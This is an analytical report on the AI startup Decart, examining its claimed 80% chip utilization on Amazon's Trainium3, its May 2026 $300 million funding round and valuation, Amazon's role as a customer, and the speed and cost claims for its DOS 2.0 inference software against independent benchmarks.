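A hypothetical model that needs 20 trillion operations per frame would do 2.0 petaflops of useful work at 100 frames per second (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second). Trainium3's peak is 2.52 petaflops in the 8-bit format FP8, so a single chip would be running at about 80% MFU. At 30% MFU, the same chip would do 0.76 petaflops and produce 38 frames per second.

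The result depends on the number format, because the chip is much faster with 8-bit numbers. AWS's *Trainium3 Architecture* gives these peaks, in teraflops (thousandths of a petaflop):

| Format | Trainium2 peak | Trainium3 peak | 80% of Trainium3 peak | 30% of Trainium3 peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP8 (8-bit) | 1,299 | 2,517 | 2,014 | 755 |
| BF16 (16-bit) | 667 | 671 | 537 | 201 |

Nafea Bshara, who heads Annapurna Labs, said in Decart's funding announcement of May 2026 that Lucy 2 "exceeds 80% Model FLOPS Utilization". Orian Leitersdorf had given the same figure in December. Neither specified the number format, so the claim could mean either 2.0 or 0.54 petaflops of useful work.

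Engineers also differ on which peak to use. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) compares even 8-bit training runs with the BF16 peak. By that convention, an 8-bit model doing 537 teraflops of useful work on Trainium3 would score 80% but use 21% of the chip's 8-bit peak.

Another of Decart's figures suggests that Lucy 2 does use 8-bit arithmetic. Orian Leitersdorf said the model ran twice as fast on Trainium3 as on Trainium2. Peak 8-bit speed almost doubled between the two generations, but peak BF16 speed hardly changed, so a BF16 model that already used most of Trainium2's capacity would have gained almost nothing. Alternatively, something else may have limited the model's speed on Trainium2, such as the links between chips, which also doubled in speed.

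It is also unclear whether the 80% refers to MFU. In his keynote appearance, Dean Leitersdorf described it as utilization of the chip's tensor cores, which is an easier target. In the 640-wide layer example, the tensor engine could be busy all the time while MFU stayed below 63%, because much of the second pass is empty. Anthropic reported over 90% tensor-engine utilization for its own Trainium3 kernels in *AWS Trn3 UltraServers*, so 80% would be less remarkable by this measure. However, Bshara, whose company designed the chip, and Orian Leitersdorf both said MFU.

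If the figure is true MFU, it is very high, since Amazon says the industry considers 40 to 50% well optimized. But in the same article, it reports that Odyssey, another start-up building world models, also reached 80% on Trainium3 with minimal support from Amazon, which makes it harder to credit Decart's result to unique skill. Both figures come from companies with an interest in promoting the chip, and neither Decart nor Amazon has published the operation counts and timings needed to check them.

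### Why video keeps a chip busier than text

A chip can calculate only as fast as data arrives. *Beyond Next-Token Prediction* (2025) explains the usual test for this limit, which divides a chip's peak speed by its memory bandwidth. For Trainium3 in 8-bit mode, that is 2,517 trillion operations per second divided by 4.9 trillion bytes per second, or about 514 operations per byte. If a model does fewer operations than this on each byte it reads, memory bandwidth limits its speed, and the chip's compute engines are idle some of the time.

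When a language model generates text for one user, it produces one token at a time. For each token, it reads every active parameter from memory and uses it in one multiplication and one addition. With 8-bit parameters, that is two operations per byte, which would limit Trainium3 to about 0.4% of its peak computing speed.

A video model processes all the patches of a frame together and uses each parameter for every patch. Wan 2.1 compresses an 81-frame clip at 480 by 832 pixels to 21 frames, then divides it into 32,760 patches, or 1,560 per compressed frame. Even a model working on one compressed frame at a time would do about 3,120 operations per byte, six times the number needed to keep Trainium3 busy. A live video model can therefore use a chip well while serving a single user. *Runway Characters* confirms that its model is limited by computing speed, not memory, even with one user at a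 time.

Companies that serve text can narrow the gap by handling many users' requests together, so that each parameter read serves all of them. But *Optimus* (2026) found that an Nvidia A100 needed a batch of about 512 requests to approach full use. Popular language models also contain groups of parameters called experts and use only a few of them for each token, which makes it harder to share each read. *A Multi-Engine Dataflow for MoE Decoding on AWS Tranium* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that, for one such model on Trainium3, loading the experts took 56% of the total time.

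Doing enough computation for each byte moved makes high MFU possible but does not guarantee it. *Video Killed the Energy Budget* (2025) found that Wan 2.1 reached about 46% of an H100's BF16 peak. Training a language model also processes many tokens at once, yet the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% MFU for its main training phase on Nvidia's B300. The nature of video therefore explains why Lucy 2 could reach a higher MFU than text generation, but raising MFU from 46% to 80% would also require a chip, model and kernels that suit one another.

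### Four times faster than what?

Decart also said its video ran up to four times faster on Trainium3 than on GPUs. Leitersdorf told Calcalist that Decart had reached at most 26 frames per second on a GPU and was approaching 101 on Trainium. Orian Leitersdorf said Trainium2 was twice as fast as "state-of-the-art GPUs" and Trainium3 was twice as fast as Trainium2.

Decart made the measurements itself, on its own model. In a statement published by AWS, it attributed the figure to "early testing" against unnamed "top GPUs" and said that latency had fallen from 40 to 10 milliseconds. The drop in latency is the same gain in different units, because 25 frames per second is one frame every 40 milliseconds and 100 per second is one every 10. Amazon's *Trainium3 UltraServers now available* (2025) omits these qualifications and says that Decart "is achieving" the fourfold gain, at half the cost of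 GPUs.

Decart said it got twice as much for its money, which is the relevant gain for a customer trying to reduce its bill. If Trainium produced four times as many frames but only twice as many per dollar, the Trainium setup must have cost about twice as much per hour. Decart may have used more chips, or more expensive ones.

The comparison may have been with Nvidia's Hopper chips, because the 40 milliseconds is close to the time per frame that Decart had reported for MirageLSD, which it tuned for Hopper. Nvidia already had a faster generation. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) lists the BF16 peak of Nvidia's GB200 as 2,500 teraflops per GPU, 3.7 times that of Trainium3. Trainium3 could be four times faster than the GB200 only if the GB200 sat idle most of the time or the two chips used different number formats.

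A twofold saving is still more than Amazon usually promises. According to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), Amazon markets Trainium more on cost than on peak speed, and claims 30 to 40% better performance for the price than comparable GPU services. Decart's saving may be larger because it had designed its model for the chip. If so, a customer with an ordinary model should expect to save less.

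### What each side gained

Amazon needed examples like this. SemiAnalysis' *AWS Trainium3 Deep Dive* describes the previous generation, Trainium2, as aimed at Anthropic and at Bedrock, Amazon's own service for running AI models. Decart was an outside customer with an unusually demanding use that a conference audience could watch, and the audience would have seen the video stutter if the chips had fallen behind.

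Amazon also had its own reasons to want fast video generation. In October 2026 it announced that Trainium was helping to run the diffusion models behind its basketball highlights, with latency more than 40% lower (Amazon, 2026). It said the chip suited these models because they take in and produce large blocks of numbers.

The main benefit for Decart was cheaper computing. Leitersdorf told Calcalist that customers do not care which chip Decart uses and that Amazon's chips let it cut costs significantly. He also said Decart had become one of Amazon's largest AI-chip customers after Anthropic. Decart has not disclosed how many chips it uses, but the number could be far below Anthropic's, which was almost a million Trainium2 chips.

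Amazon also offered a way to reach customers. In December 2025 Decart said its models would soon be available through Bedrock. By May 2026 it had a commercial agreement with AWS and a joint sales effort aimed at media, retail, advertising and robotics companies, which could connect to Decart's models through an API. The announcement did not include prices, volumes or revenue targets.

The partnership tied some of Decart's work to Amazon, because kernels written in NKI run only on Amazon's chips. Decart limited that dependence by continuing to support Nvidia GPUs and Google TPUs in the optimization software it sold to others.

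## 18 May 2026: who invested, at what price, and why

On 18 May 2026 Decart announced $300 million of new funding from ten firms and said its total had passed $450 million. Nvidia was one of the investors, even though Decart had promoted Amazon's chips, which compete with Nvidia's GPUs. Decart had previously raised $153 million, so the new round was almost twice the size of all the earlier ones combined.

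Radical Ventures, a Toronto firm that invests in AI companies, led the round. Hemmadi (2026) reports in *Decart’s US$300M fundraise is the latest big AI bet* that the money came from Radical's growth fund of nearly US$800 million, and cites data from PitchBook, which tracks private investments, showing that this was the largest round Radical had led alone. Radical broke that record 17 days later, on 4 June, when it led a $400 million round for a robotics start-up, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia-Backed Robotics Firm Generalist AI Valued at $2 Billion* (2026).

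Sources disagree on whether the Decart round was a Series B or a Series C. Radical's managing partner calls it a Series C, which makes sense because the August 2025 round was a Series B. Hemmadi and InvestGame call it a Series B, and Decart didn't give it a letter.

### Ten firms and a few famous names

Most of the investors did not publish their reasons. The interests in this table are inferences from each firm's business and the products Decart was selling.

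| Investor | New or returning | Likely interest |
|---|---|---|
| Radical Ventures | New, lead | Financial return |
| Nvidia | New | Live video needs many AI chips, and Decart's software tunes models for Nvidia's GPUs |
| Atreides Management | New | Financial return; it often backs chip companies |
| Valor Equity Partners | New | Financial return |
| Adobe Ventures | New | Adobe sells video-editing software, and Lucy edits video |
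| eBay Ventures | New | Online shoppers could use Lucy to try on clothes |
| Toyota Ventures | New | Decart was developing Oasis to simulate environments for robots and vehicles |
| Sequoia Capital, Benchmark, Zeev Ventures | Returning | Keeping their share of the company as it issued new stock |

Decart also named several individual backers. Andrej Karpathy co-founded OpenAI and once ran AI at Tesla, and InvestGame reported that he was now working at Anthropic. Michael Eisner is a former chief executive of Disney, and Moritz Baier-Lentz invests in games companies. "The Nintendo family" means the Yamauchi family, which founded Nintendo and invests through a family office. Media and games companies were an obvious market for Decart's video models, so these backers could offer contacts as well as money.

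It is unclear whether all of them bought shares in this round. Decart called them "individual backers" without saying when they had invested. CTech's *Nvidia backs Israeli AI unicorn Decart in $300 million funding round* counted them in the May round, but Globes' *Israeli AI co Decart mulls $5b exit* (2026) listed them among the earlier investors. Preqin's *Decart*, a profile in a database of private deals, provides some further evidence for the Yamauchi family by naming its family office as a participant. Preqin puts the round at $299.99 million and adds four smaller funds that Decart did not mention: Manhattan Venture Partners, Alpha Partners, Valley Capital Partners and Volantis Capital Management.

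Decart did not say how much each investor paid. The only reported figure is for Nvidia, which invested about $100 million according to Globes' *Nvidia invests about $100m in Israel AI co Decart*, published seven weeks before the announcement. If that is right, Radical and the other investors together put in at most $200 million. A lead investor usually puts in the most, so Radical probably invested between $100 million and $200 million, or between an eighth and a quarter of its growth fund.

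In return, Radical's managing partner, Jordan Jacobs, joined the board alongside the founders, Sequoia and Benchmark. Jacobs did not mention a seat for Nvidia.

Sequoia also had money in companies that Decart hoped to compete with. Holmes wrote in *Why Sequoia’s Shaun Maguire is Betting on a Year-Old AI Video Startup* that the firm owned shares in OpenAI and stood to get a stake in xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. So the fact that Sequoia invested in Decart again does not show that it expected Decart to beat the larger labs.

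### Amazon's role

Some reports mistakenly counted Amazon among the investors. Israel National News' *Israeli startup Decart raises $300 million in funding round* described the round as "backed by NVIDIA and Amazon". The mistake was easy to make because Decart's own announcement was titled "Tech Leaders Back the Company as Both Customers and Investors", and its paragraph listing the investors began with Amazon.

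But Amazon appears in that paragraph as one of Decart's "strategic customers", and Decart left it out of the list of participants. CTech and InvestGame also described Amazon as a customer, and Preqin's longer list of investors does not include it. Jacobs, who as a new board member should have known who owned the company, called Amazon "an early anchor API customer across multiple product lines".

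Later estimates of who owned Decart also leave little room for a large Amazon stake. Globes' *Amazon confirms Decart acquisition* (2026) put the founders and employees at about 70%, leaving roughly 30% for all outside investors. At the reported valuations, and allowing for the way each new round shrinks earlier holdings, the four announced rounds would account for these shares of the company:

| Round | Share bought | Share left after May 2026 |
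|---|---|---|
| Seed, October 2024 | 21% | 17.6% |
| Series A, December 2024 | 6.4% | 5.7% |
| Series B, August 2025 | 3.2% | 3.0% |
| May 2026 | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| Total | | 33.8% |

The announced rounds already account for slightly more than the whole outside share, so Amazon is unlikely to have bought a large stake separately, though the figures are too rough to rule out a small one. Commercial agreements sometimes give large customers warrants, which are rights to buy shares later at a fixed price, but Decart did not mention any when it described its agreement with Amazon. In August, Globes listed the main outside shareholders as Benchmark, Sequoia, Radical and Zeev. The evidence therefore supports Decart's description of Amazon as a customer.

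The announcement's title is misleading in another way. Decart said it was already working with the investors on sales, but the only customer it named was Amazon, which was not an investor.

Amazon paid for access to Decart's models, while Decart rented large numbers of Trainium chips from Amazon. Neither company has said which payment was larger, so it is unclear whether Decart made money from the relationship overall.

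### The price

Decart did not disclose a valuation. Globes' *Decart raises $300m including Nvidia investment* (2026) and Deutscher's *Amazon acquires key assets of AI startup Decart for reported $7.5B* (2026) both attributed a figure of $4 billion to the Wall Street Journal. SiliconANGLE's *Decart raises $300M for its AI optimization software, world models* (2026) gave "nearly $4 billion" without a source. CTech called the figure an estimate, and ActuIA's *Why Nvidia is Betting on Decart* called it unconfirmed. Most of these reports may rely on the same newspaper story, so their agreement adds little evidence that the figure is correct.

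In March, Globes had reported a higher valuation of $4.5 billion. That report appears to describe the same round, since it named both Nvidia and Radical as investors. The terms may have changed before the announcement, or Globes' source may have been wrong. Globes used $4 billion in August, so the lower figure has better support.

It also matters whether the $4 billion includes the new money. The best measure of how much more the new investors paid is the change in the price of one share. If a company issues no shares between two rounds, the number of shares just before the new round is the same as just after the old one. The change in price is then:

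$$\frac{\text{new share price}}{\text{old share price}}=\frac{\text{new pre-money valuation}}{\text{old post-money valuation}}$$

If August's $3.1 billion was post-money, the reported figures give these results:

| Reported valuation | Pre-money | Post-money | Share of company bought | Rise in share price since August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4 billion, post-money | $3.7 billion | $4.0 billion | 7.5% | 19% |
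| $4 billion, pre-money | $4.0 billion | $4.3 billion | 7.0% | 29% |
| $4.5 billion, post-money (Globes, March) | $4.2 billion | $4.5 billion | 6.7% | 35% |

Only InvestGame specifies whether the valuation is pre-money or post-money. It reports post-money, so the top row is the best estimate. If August's $3.1 billion was a pre-money figure, the rise was only 16%. Any new shares that Decart set aside for staff between the rounds would reduce the rise further.

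Decart's valuation had risen much faster before August 2025. It went up about sixfold between December 2024 and August 2025, or around 25% a month, and then by about 2% a month until May 2026, or roughly 25% a year. Most of the increase since December 2024 had therefore happened by August 2025. InvestGame called the whole rise an eightfold step-up in 17 months and compared it with a typical three to four times for AI infrastructure companies.

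The smaller rise is nevertheless better evidence of what Decart was worth. Existing shareholders had supplied most of the money in August. This time an outsider led the round at a higher price, which suggests that the August price did not just reflect the existing investors' optimism. Nvidia's investment is weaker evidence, because a chip maker can have reasons to invest other than a return on the shares.

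Even so, buying 7.5% of a company for $300 million does not mean that someone would pay $4 billion for all of it. Venture investors usually buy preferred shares, which let them choose between getting their money back first in a sale and taking their percentage of the price. Suppose the new investors had this right, ranked ahead of everyone else, and Decart was later sold for $1 billion. Their 7.5% would be worth $75 million, but they could take back their $300 million instead. The founders' ordinary shares would have no such protection, so each would be worth less than the new investors paid per share. Decart did not disclose the terms, so how much of the $4 billion reflected such protections is unknown.

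### Radical's reasons

In *The World Model Infrastructure Layer*, a post on Radical's blog, Jacobs argues that although language models can reason and write code, AI for the physical world needs models of surroundings that persist and react as real ones do. World models could meet this need, but only if they run fast and cheaply enough for customers to use them. Radical invested because it thought Decart had both the models and the software to run them.

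Jacobs puts the software "at the core of the company". It works on Nvidia, Amazon and Google chips and fits into a customer's existing systems. According to SiliconANGLE, developers normally have to tune a model separately for each kind of chip, which can take months. Decart said its software cut this to a few weeks, which would make it easier for a customer to switch chips when prices or supplies change.

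The founders were another attraction. Jacobs pointed out that Dean Leitersdorf had been the Technion's youngest PhD graduate until his brother Orian broke the record by finishing at 21. In another post, which Hemmadi quoted, Jacobs called Decart's technical team "among the most extraordinary" Radical had ever seen.

Radical also knew both parts of Decart's business from earlier investments. It had backed World Labs, which builds world models, and CentML, which had technology similar to Decart's for running AI models more efficiently. Nvidia, a chip maker, had already bought CentML.

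The post adds little to Decart's own case and shows little of what Radical learned from examining the company's accounts and technology. It contains no revenue, growth rate or estimate of the market. Many of its performance claims come from Decart's announcement, sometimes in the same words. Jacobs broadened one of them by writing that "Decart's systems" achieved 80% utilization on Trainium, when Bshara had given that figure for Lucy 2 alone. Radical may have had better evidence that it did not publish.

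### What the money was for

Decart said it would use the money to expand its infrastructure platform, sell to more large companies through partnerships, and speed up work on its world models. It promised new versions of Lucy and Oasis within weeks. Preqin also lists hiring and more computing capacity as uses for the money. Decart did not say how it would divide the $300 million.

Decart could have kept going for some time without a new round, unless its spending had risen sharply since August 2025. The company said it had spent less than $10 million of its investors' money by then, so it should have had more than $140 million left after that month's round.

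Decart's costs were growing. It had a little over 60 employees in August 2025, and by November 2026 Globes was referring to "hundreds". It was also training models for robotics and live video, and selling software for three families of chips. A second motive was probably access to the investors' own businesses. Toyota could test simulations for robots, for example, and eBay could offer virtual try-on to millions of shoppers. Even a company with plenty of cash might sell 7.5% of its shares to gain partners like these.

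### The case that the price was too high

Decart said publicly only that it had "significant revenue" from cloud providers, AI labs and the largest data-center operators. The Next Web pointed out that the company had not disclosed its current rate of revenue or named the large cloud companies that licensed its software. In October, *Why Amazon might pay billions for Decart, a 3-year-old AI startup* (Bishop, 2026) noted that the company still had not disclosed its revenue.

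The price looks steep against the available revenue estimates. Contrary Research had put revenue at no more than $10 million in August 2025, and $4 billion is at least 400 times that. Leitersdorf's "tens of millions" would give a lower multiple, about 80 if it meant $50 million. Revenue had probably grown by May, but Decart did not say by how much.

Decart would also have to grow a great deal to justify the price. If Radical wanted to triple its money and expected later rounds to reduce its share of the company by a fifth, Decart would have to be worth $15 billion. At a valuation of ten times annual revenue, it would need $1.5 billion a year in sales.

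In August 2026, people in the market who knew Decart told Globes that its sales were low and that it had changed its product focus. They doubted that anyone wanted to buy the company and thought its engineers would attract a buyer more than its products. The complaint about focus has some support. A year earlier, Decart had told Garfinkle that it wanted a billion people to install its product on their phones, but in the May announcement it described itself as "general-purpose AI infrastructure" for entire industries. Decart had sold infrastructure software from the beginning, though, and that business had always paid its bills, so the change was partly a return to it.

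Jacobs answered that live video had vast possible uses in robotics, shopping, advertising and games, and that Decart had built the software that made it practical for all of them. On this view, current revenue was a poor guide to Decart's potential because the market barely existed. The argument depends on Decart staying ahead, and Odyssey's matching result on Trainium suggests that rivals could catch up.

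A stronger argument for the price, which does not depend on new markets, is that Decart could be worth far more to one very large buyer than its sales alone would justify. A large cloud company might spend $10 billion a year on AI computing. If Decart's software saved it 5% of that, or $500 million a year, a $4 billion purchase would pay for itself in eight years even if Decart never sold another licence. Radical and the other minority investors would profit from this only if such a buyer appeared and decided against building the software itself.

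Six months later, Amazon agreed to a deal at a reported price nearly twice the May valuation. The deal covered Decart's optimization software and technical staff but not Lucy or Oasis. Although the critics had wrongly doubted that anyone would buy, they had largely predicted what a buyer would want.

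## May 2026: DOS 2.0 and what its speed figures show

Decart released DOS 2.0, a new version of its optimization software, on the day it announced the funding. Decart said the software generated over 1,600 tokens per second for AI agents, compared with an industry average of about 200, and up to 100 frames per second of full-HD video. Tokens are the units of text, often parts of words, that a language model reads and writes. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, so delays in generating text accumulate. Writing 20,000 tokens during a task takes 100 seconds at 200 tokens per second and 12.5 seconds at 1,600.

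Decart also claimed that it ran live AI eight times faster than any comparable system on equivalent hardware and more than 100 times as cost-efficiently. DOS covers training as well, but the announcement included no training speeds.

### What software can do between a model and a chip

A finished model specifies which calculations to do but not how a particular chip should do them, so software can save time in several ways.

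One way to increase speed is to write better kernels. The cloud company Crusoe found that one kernel performed poorly on some of the table sizes in the language model Kimi K2.6. Its engineers optimized that kernel and gained about 40 tokens per second, in a service that reached 430.

Fusion combines several kernels into one so that intermediate results stay on the chip. Suppose a model has to multiply each of 100 million numbers by a constant, add another constant, and replace any negative result with zero. With a separate kernel for each operation, the chip reads all the numbers from main memory and writes them back three times. A fused kernel reads each number once, does all three operations, and writes the result once. If each number takes two bytes and the memory moves 8 terabytes per second, the totals are:

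| Method | Trips to memory | Data moved | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three kernels | 6 | 1.2 GB | 150 microseconds |
| One fused kernel | 2 | 0.4 GB | 50 microseconds |

The arithmetic is the same, but moving the data takes a third of the time. Fusion is harder when an operation needs the whole table before it can start, because the table may not fit on the chip.

A compiler translates a model into instructions for one kind of chip. It can fuse common sequences of operations automatically, though engineers still write kernels by hand where the compiler does a poor job. Software can also quantize the model, which means storing its numbers in fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 cuts the data to a quarter but may lower the quality of the output. Software can also split a model across several chips, which then have to exchange results.

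Decart has confirmed some of this. Its product page for DOS, *Unlock the full potential of AI compute*, describes tuning kernels, compilers and the software that runs them for each chip. In July 2026 the company disclosed that a model it had developed with DOS used fused kernels, as Deutscher reported. Decart also runs a text service called Cogito on DOS, and the service's documentation shows two more of the techniques in use. Cogito offers a 4-bit version of the language model GLM-5.2, and it runs one version of Kimi K2.6 on two groups of eight Nvidia B300 chips, one to read the prompt and the other to write the answer.

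Decart has published little else about how DOS works. Deutscher noted that it is unclear whether Decart presents its compilers as an alternative to chip makers' own.

### How 200 tokens per second can become 1,600

Memory speed limits how fast a language model can write for one user, because the chip has to read all the active parameters for every token:

$$\text{maximum tokens per second}=\frac{\text{memory bandwidth}}{\text{bytes read per token}}$$

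Generating one token with a hypothetical model that has 20 billion active parameters of two bytes each requires reading 40 gigabytes. A chip that reads 8 terabytes per second takes 5 milliseconds to do this, so it can generate at most 200 tokens per second. If eight chips each read an eighth of the parameters and lose no time exchanging results, they take 0.625 milliseconds and can generate at most 1,600 tokens per second.

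Decart compared these same two figures, and here the difference between them comes entirely from adding seven chips. Eight chips also cost eight times as much to run as one, so the cost per token is unchanged.

Speculative decoding can also raise the number. A small model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. The large model accepts the drafted tokens up to the first mistake, so reading its parameters once can produce several tokens. The gain depends on how predictable the text is.

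Starting from the same 200 tokens per second, any of these changes would give 1,600:

| Setup | Tokens per second | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Eight chips, perfect split | 1,600 | Eight times the hardware |
| One chip, 4-bit numbers, two tokens accepted per pass | 1,600 | Possibly lower quality |
| One chip, 4-bit numbers, half as many active parameters | 1,600 | Probably a less capable model |
| One chip, eight users at 200 each | 1,600 in total | No user gets a faster answer |

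Decart's comparison means little because the announcement did not give the model, the number of chips, the number of simultaneous users or the quality of the output.

### What Decart probably measured

The DOS product page gives a slightly lower speed, 1,500 tokens per second, for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b* lists 117 billion parameters, of which 5.1 billion are active for each token. If every active parameter took 4 bits, generating each token would require reading about 2.55 gigabytes, and a single chip with 8 terabytes per second of bandwidth could in theory generate over 3,000 tokens per second.

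Real systems have fallen well short of that limit. Signal65's *AI On-Premises* (2025) tested gpt-oss-120b on a single Nvidia H200 and measured 190 tokens per second for one user. The H200's memory can be read at 4.8 terabytes per second, enough for nearly 1,900 tokens per second.

As in live video, starting kernels takes time. A model with 40 layers and ten kernels per layer starts 400 kernels for each token. If the chip sits idle for 2 microseconds each time, the delays total 0.8 milliseconds, more than the 0.625 milliseconds available per token at 1,600 tokens per second. Fusion helps here too by reducing the number of starts.

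Signal65's results also show how much a headline number depends on what it counts:

| Simultaneous users | Output per user | Total output | Total including input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 190 | 190 | 2,764 |
| 8 | 95 | 760 | 8,076 |
| 32 | 51 | 1,632 | 15,537 |
| 128 | 21 | 2,668 | 21,032 |

In September 2025, one H200 exceeded 1,600 tokens per second across all 32 users combined. The speed for a single user also exceeded 1,600 tokens per second if the count includes the tokens the model read.

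Decart probably meant the speed for one user. The DOS page has a chart of total output per chip against speed per user on Nvidia GPUs, and the speed axis runs to 1,700. Plotting the two together is the right way to compare systems, but the page does not identify the systems behind the "market average" that DOS beats.

The 200-token baseline is reasonable for gpt-oss-120b but too high for many larger models. Cerebras (2025), a chip maker that competes with Nvidia, cited tests in which most vendors ran gpt-oss-120b at between 100 and 300 tokens per second. A week before DOS 2.0 came out, CoreWeave (2026) published a chart ranking 11 providers of Kimi K2.6. CoreWeave was the fastest at 205 tokens per second, and the median was 78. Kimi K2.6 has about 32 billion active parameters, roughly six times as many as gpt-oss-120b, so at equal precision, running it at 255 tokens per second would take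 as much memory bandwidth as running gpt-oss-120b at 1,600.

Decart used different baselines elsewhere. On the Cogito home page, in a demonstration it labels as simulated, Decart claims to be about five times faster than a "typical fast tier" of 200 tokens per second. Decart's *Overview* claims 14 times, based on the 70 tokens per second that the provider Together publishes for models like Llama 70B. Both claims use the same Decart speed of just over 1,000 tokens per second. Llama 70B, an older model, uses all of its 70 billion parameters for every token, about 14 times as many as gpt-oss-120b, so the choice of model alone could account for the larger claim.

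Customers could not easily check these speeds. Decart's documentation says Cogito's throughput is "locked at 70 tokens/sec" while the company tunes its systems. That is also the speed of the baseline Decart claims to beat by a factor of 14. The faster tier is available only through Decart's staff. *GPT-OSS 120B*, the model's page on Decart's service, says the public fleet does not yet have capacity for that tier and refers anyone who wants benchmarks to the sales team.

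A preview version of Kimi K2.6 on Google's TPUs, labeled "ultra-fast", accepts only 9,216 tokens of context, compared with about 262,000 for the ordinary version. To generate each new token, a model has to read stored results from earlier ones, so a short limit makes high speed easier to reach. The limit also rules out many of the long tasks that agents do.

### Independent tests and rival software

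The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tests providers by sending requests to their services. Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (high) Benchmarking und Analyse von API-Anbietern* covers 20 providers of the model and gives speeds for 17, but Decart is not among them. It also reports how much of the model's accuracy each provider preserves, compared with a reference version:

| Provider | Tokens per second | Accuracy preserved |
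|---|---|---|
| Cerebras | 1,851 | 87% |
| SambaNova | 710 | 98% |
| Google Vertex | 423 | 72% |
| Nebius | 221 | 97% |
| Amazon Bedrock | 105 | 101% |

The median speed was 180, close to Decart's "industry average", but Cerebras's much higher speed raised the mean to 326. Speed alone is a poor guide, since Google's service was four times as fast as Amazon's but preserved much less of the model's accuracy. A service can lose accuracy when its provider stores numbers in too few bits or changes other settings.

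Cerebras makes a single chip from a whole silicon wafer and keeps the model's parameters in on-chip memory, so it largely avoids the limit that GPUs face. In Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120B (low) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis*, which tests the same model set to reason less, the fastest providers that don't make their own chips were Eigen AI at 681 tokens per second and Fireworks at 615. Decart's claimed 1,500 would be more than twice as fast, which would be impressive if it holds for a single user on chips that anyone can rent.

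Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis*, updated with data from late October 2026, still did not include Decart. In its tests, Cerebras was much faster than CoreWeave but also more expensive. Cerebras finished an average task in 0.9 minutes for $0.76, while CoreWeave took 10.5 minutes and charged about $0.07.

Rival software also improved quickly during 2026. NVIDIA reported running gpt-oss-120b at 500 to 600 tokens per second per user on eight B300 GPUs, with a form of speculative decoding. In August, LMSYS (2026), which develops an open-source inference engine, raised the engine's speed on one model from 288 to 606 tokens per second. Its engineers let the CPU prepare work ahead of the GPU, overlapped the start of each kernel with the end of the one before, and then improved the kernels. A better method of speculative decoding then brought the speed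 to 1,120 tokens per second.

Open-source software reached high speeds on much larger models too. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) reported 118 tokens per second for Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on 16 Nvidia GPUs. Speculative decoding raised this to 370. The cloud company DigitalOcean used vLLM's engine to run another large model, Qwen 3.5 397B, and ranked first among 12 providers measured by Artificial Analysis. vLLM cited this as evidence that the best performance doesn't require proprietary software. The result concerns a different model, so it doesn't disprove Decart's claim, but it means buyers should compare DOS with the best free engine, not an industry average.

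### Eight times, 100 times and 100 frames

Decart uses the factor of eight for several different comparisons. Its figure of 1,600 is eight times the industry average of 200. The announcement also says "8x faster than any comparable system on equivalent hardware", which is a much stronger claim, because the average provider is much slower than the fastest. The product page claims eight times the tokens per second on a TPU compared with an unspecified "baseline", and responses up to three times faster per user than "leading systems". The last figure is probably the most useful, and it roughly fits Nvidia's result, since a third of 1,500 is 500.

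The claim of 100 times the cost efficiency is harder to reconcile with the others. On the same hardware, an eightfold gain in output per chip makes each token only eight times cheaper. The remaining factor of 12.5 would have to come from changes such as a smaller model, cheaper chips or more users per chip.

Chip utilization also limits the possible savings. The video model Wan 2.1 already used about 46% of an H100's peak arithmetic speed, so no software could make it more than about 2.2 times as fast on that chip without changing the model or the number format. Generating text for a single user leaves far more room for improvement, but ordinary inference engines already achieve much of that improvement by serving many users at once.

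It is also difficult to get the highest speed and the lowest cost at the same time. SemiAnalysis measures this trade-off by varying the number of users on a chip. In its *Running Kimi K2.6 on B200*, a chip handled 4,732 tokens per second in total when each user received 30 tokens per second. When each user received 150, the total fell to 485, and the cost of a million tokens rose from 10 cents to 99 cents. A company could therefore advertise the speed from one end of this range and the cost from the other, though no customer would get both. This is why SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for gpt-oss-120b* compares chips at the same speed per user. Artificial Analysis has a similar hardware test, which finds the most users a system can serve while meeting its speed targets.

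Decart's prices don't show a hundredfold advantage. In autumn 2026 it charged $1.99 per million output tokens for GLM-5.3 through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3 (Max) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* listed the cheapest providers at $0.64, $1.80 and $1.98, so Decart's price was competitive but unremarkable. Decart's DOS page lists live video at one cent per second, or $36 per hour. That would be a hundredfold saving only against a service costing $3,600 per hour, about two and a half times the price Decart had quoted for Google's Veo 3 Fast. Decart's costs may be much lower than its prices, but it has not published enough to check them.

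The 100 frames per second nearly matched the figure Leitersdorf gave for Trainium in December 2025. Lucy 2 outputs only 30 frames per second, so the extra capacity might let one system serve three users, but no viewer would see 100 frames per second.

On the DOS page, Decart also claims 30 times as many frames per second on Trainium as an unspecified "baseline". If DOS reaches 100 frames per second, the baseline ran at only about three, which suggests that the model had not been tuned for the chip. Decart's earlier comparison with GPUs gave a factor of four, or two for the same money. The factor of 30 mostly reflects how slowly a model can run on a chip before anyone adapts it.

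### Why moving between chips is worth money

Buyers of computing power can save a lot by choosing the right chip for each model. SemiAnalysis ran GLM-5.3 on five systems at 125 tokens per second per user. A million tokens cost 1.2 cents on Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, a rack of linked chips, and 3.6 cents on both Nvidia's B300 and AMD's MI355X.

A chip that costs more per hour can still produce cheaper tokens. SemiAnalysis' *gpt-oss 120B · Performance per Dollar* puts the cost of owning a B200 at $1.73 per hour and AMD's older MI325X at $1.10. It also found that at about 49 tokens per second per user, the B200 processed ten times as many tokens, which made each token about six times cheaper. These comparisons cover only Nvidia and AMD chips. DOS works on Nvidia, Google and Amazon chips, and the differences among those could be larger or smaller.

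Decart says DOS shortens a move to another chip from months to weeks, which would add to the saving. A company that spends $10 million a month on inference and could save 30% on another chip would miss out on $18 million in savings during a six-month move, but only about $2 million during a three-week move. A company that can move quickly can also ask its current supplier for a discount. When Nvidia's chips are scarce, it can use whatever others are available, an argument Decart also used to sell Cogito.

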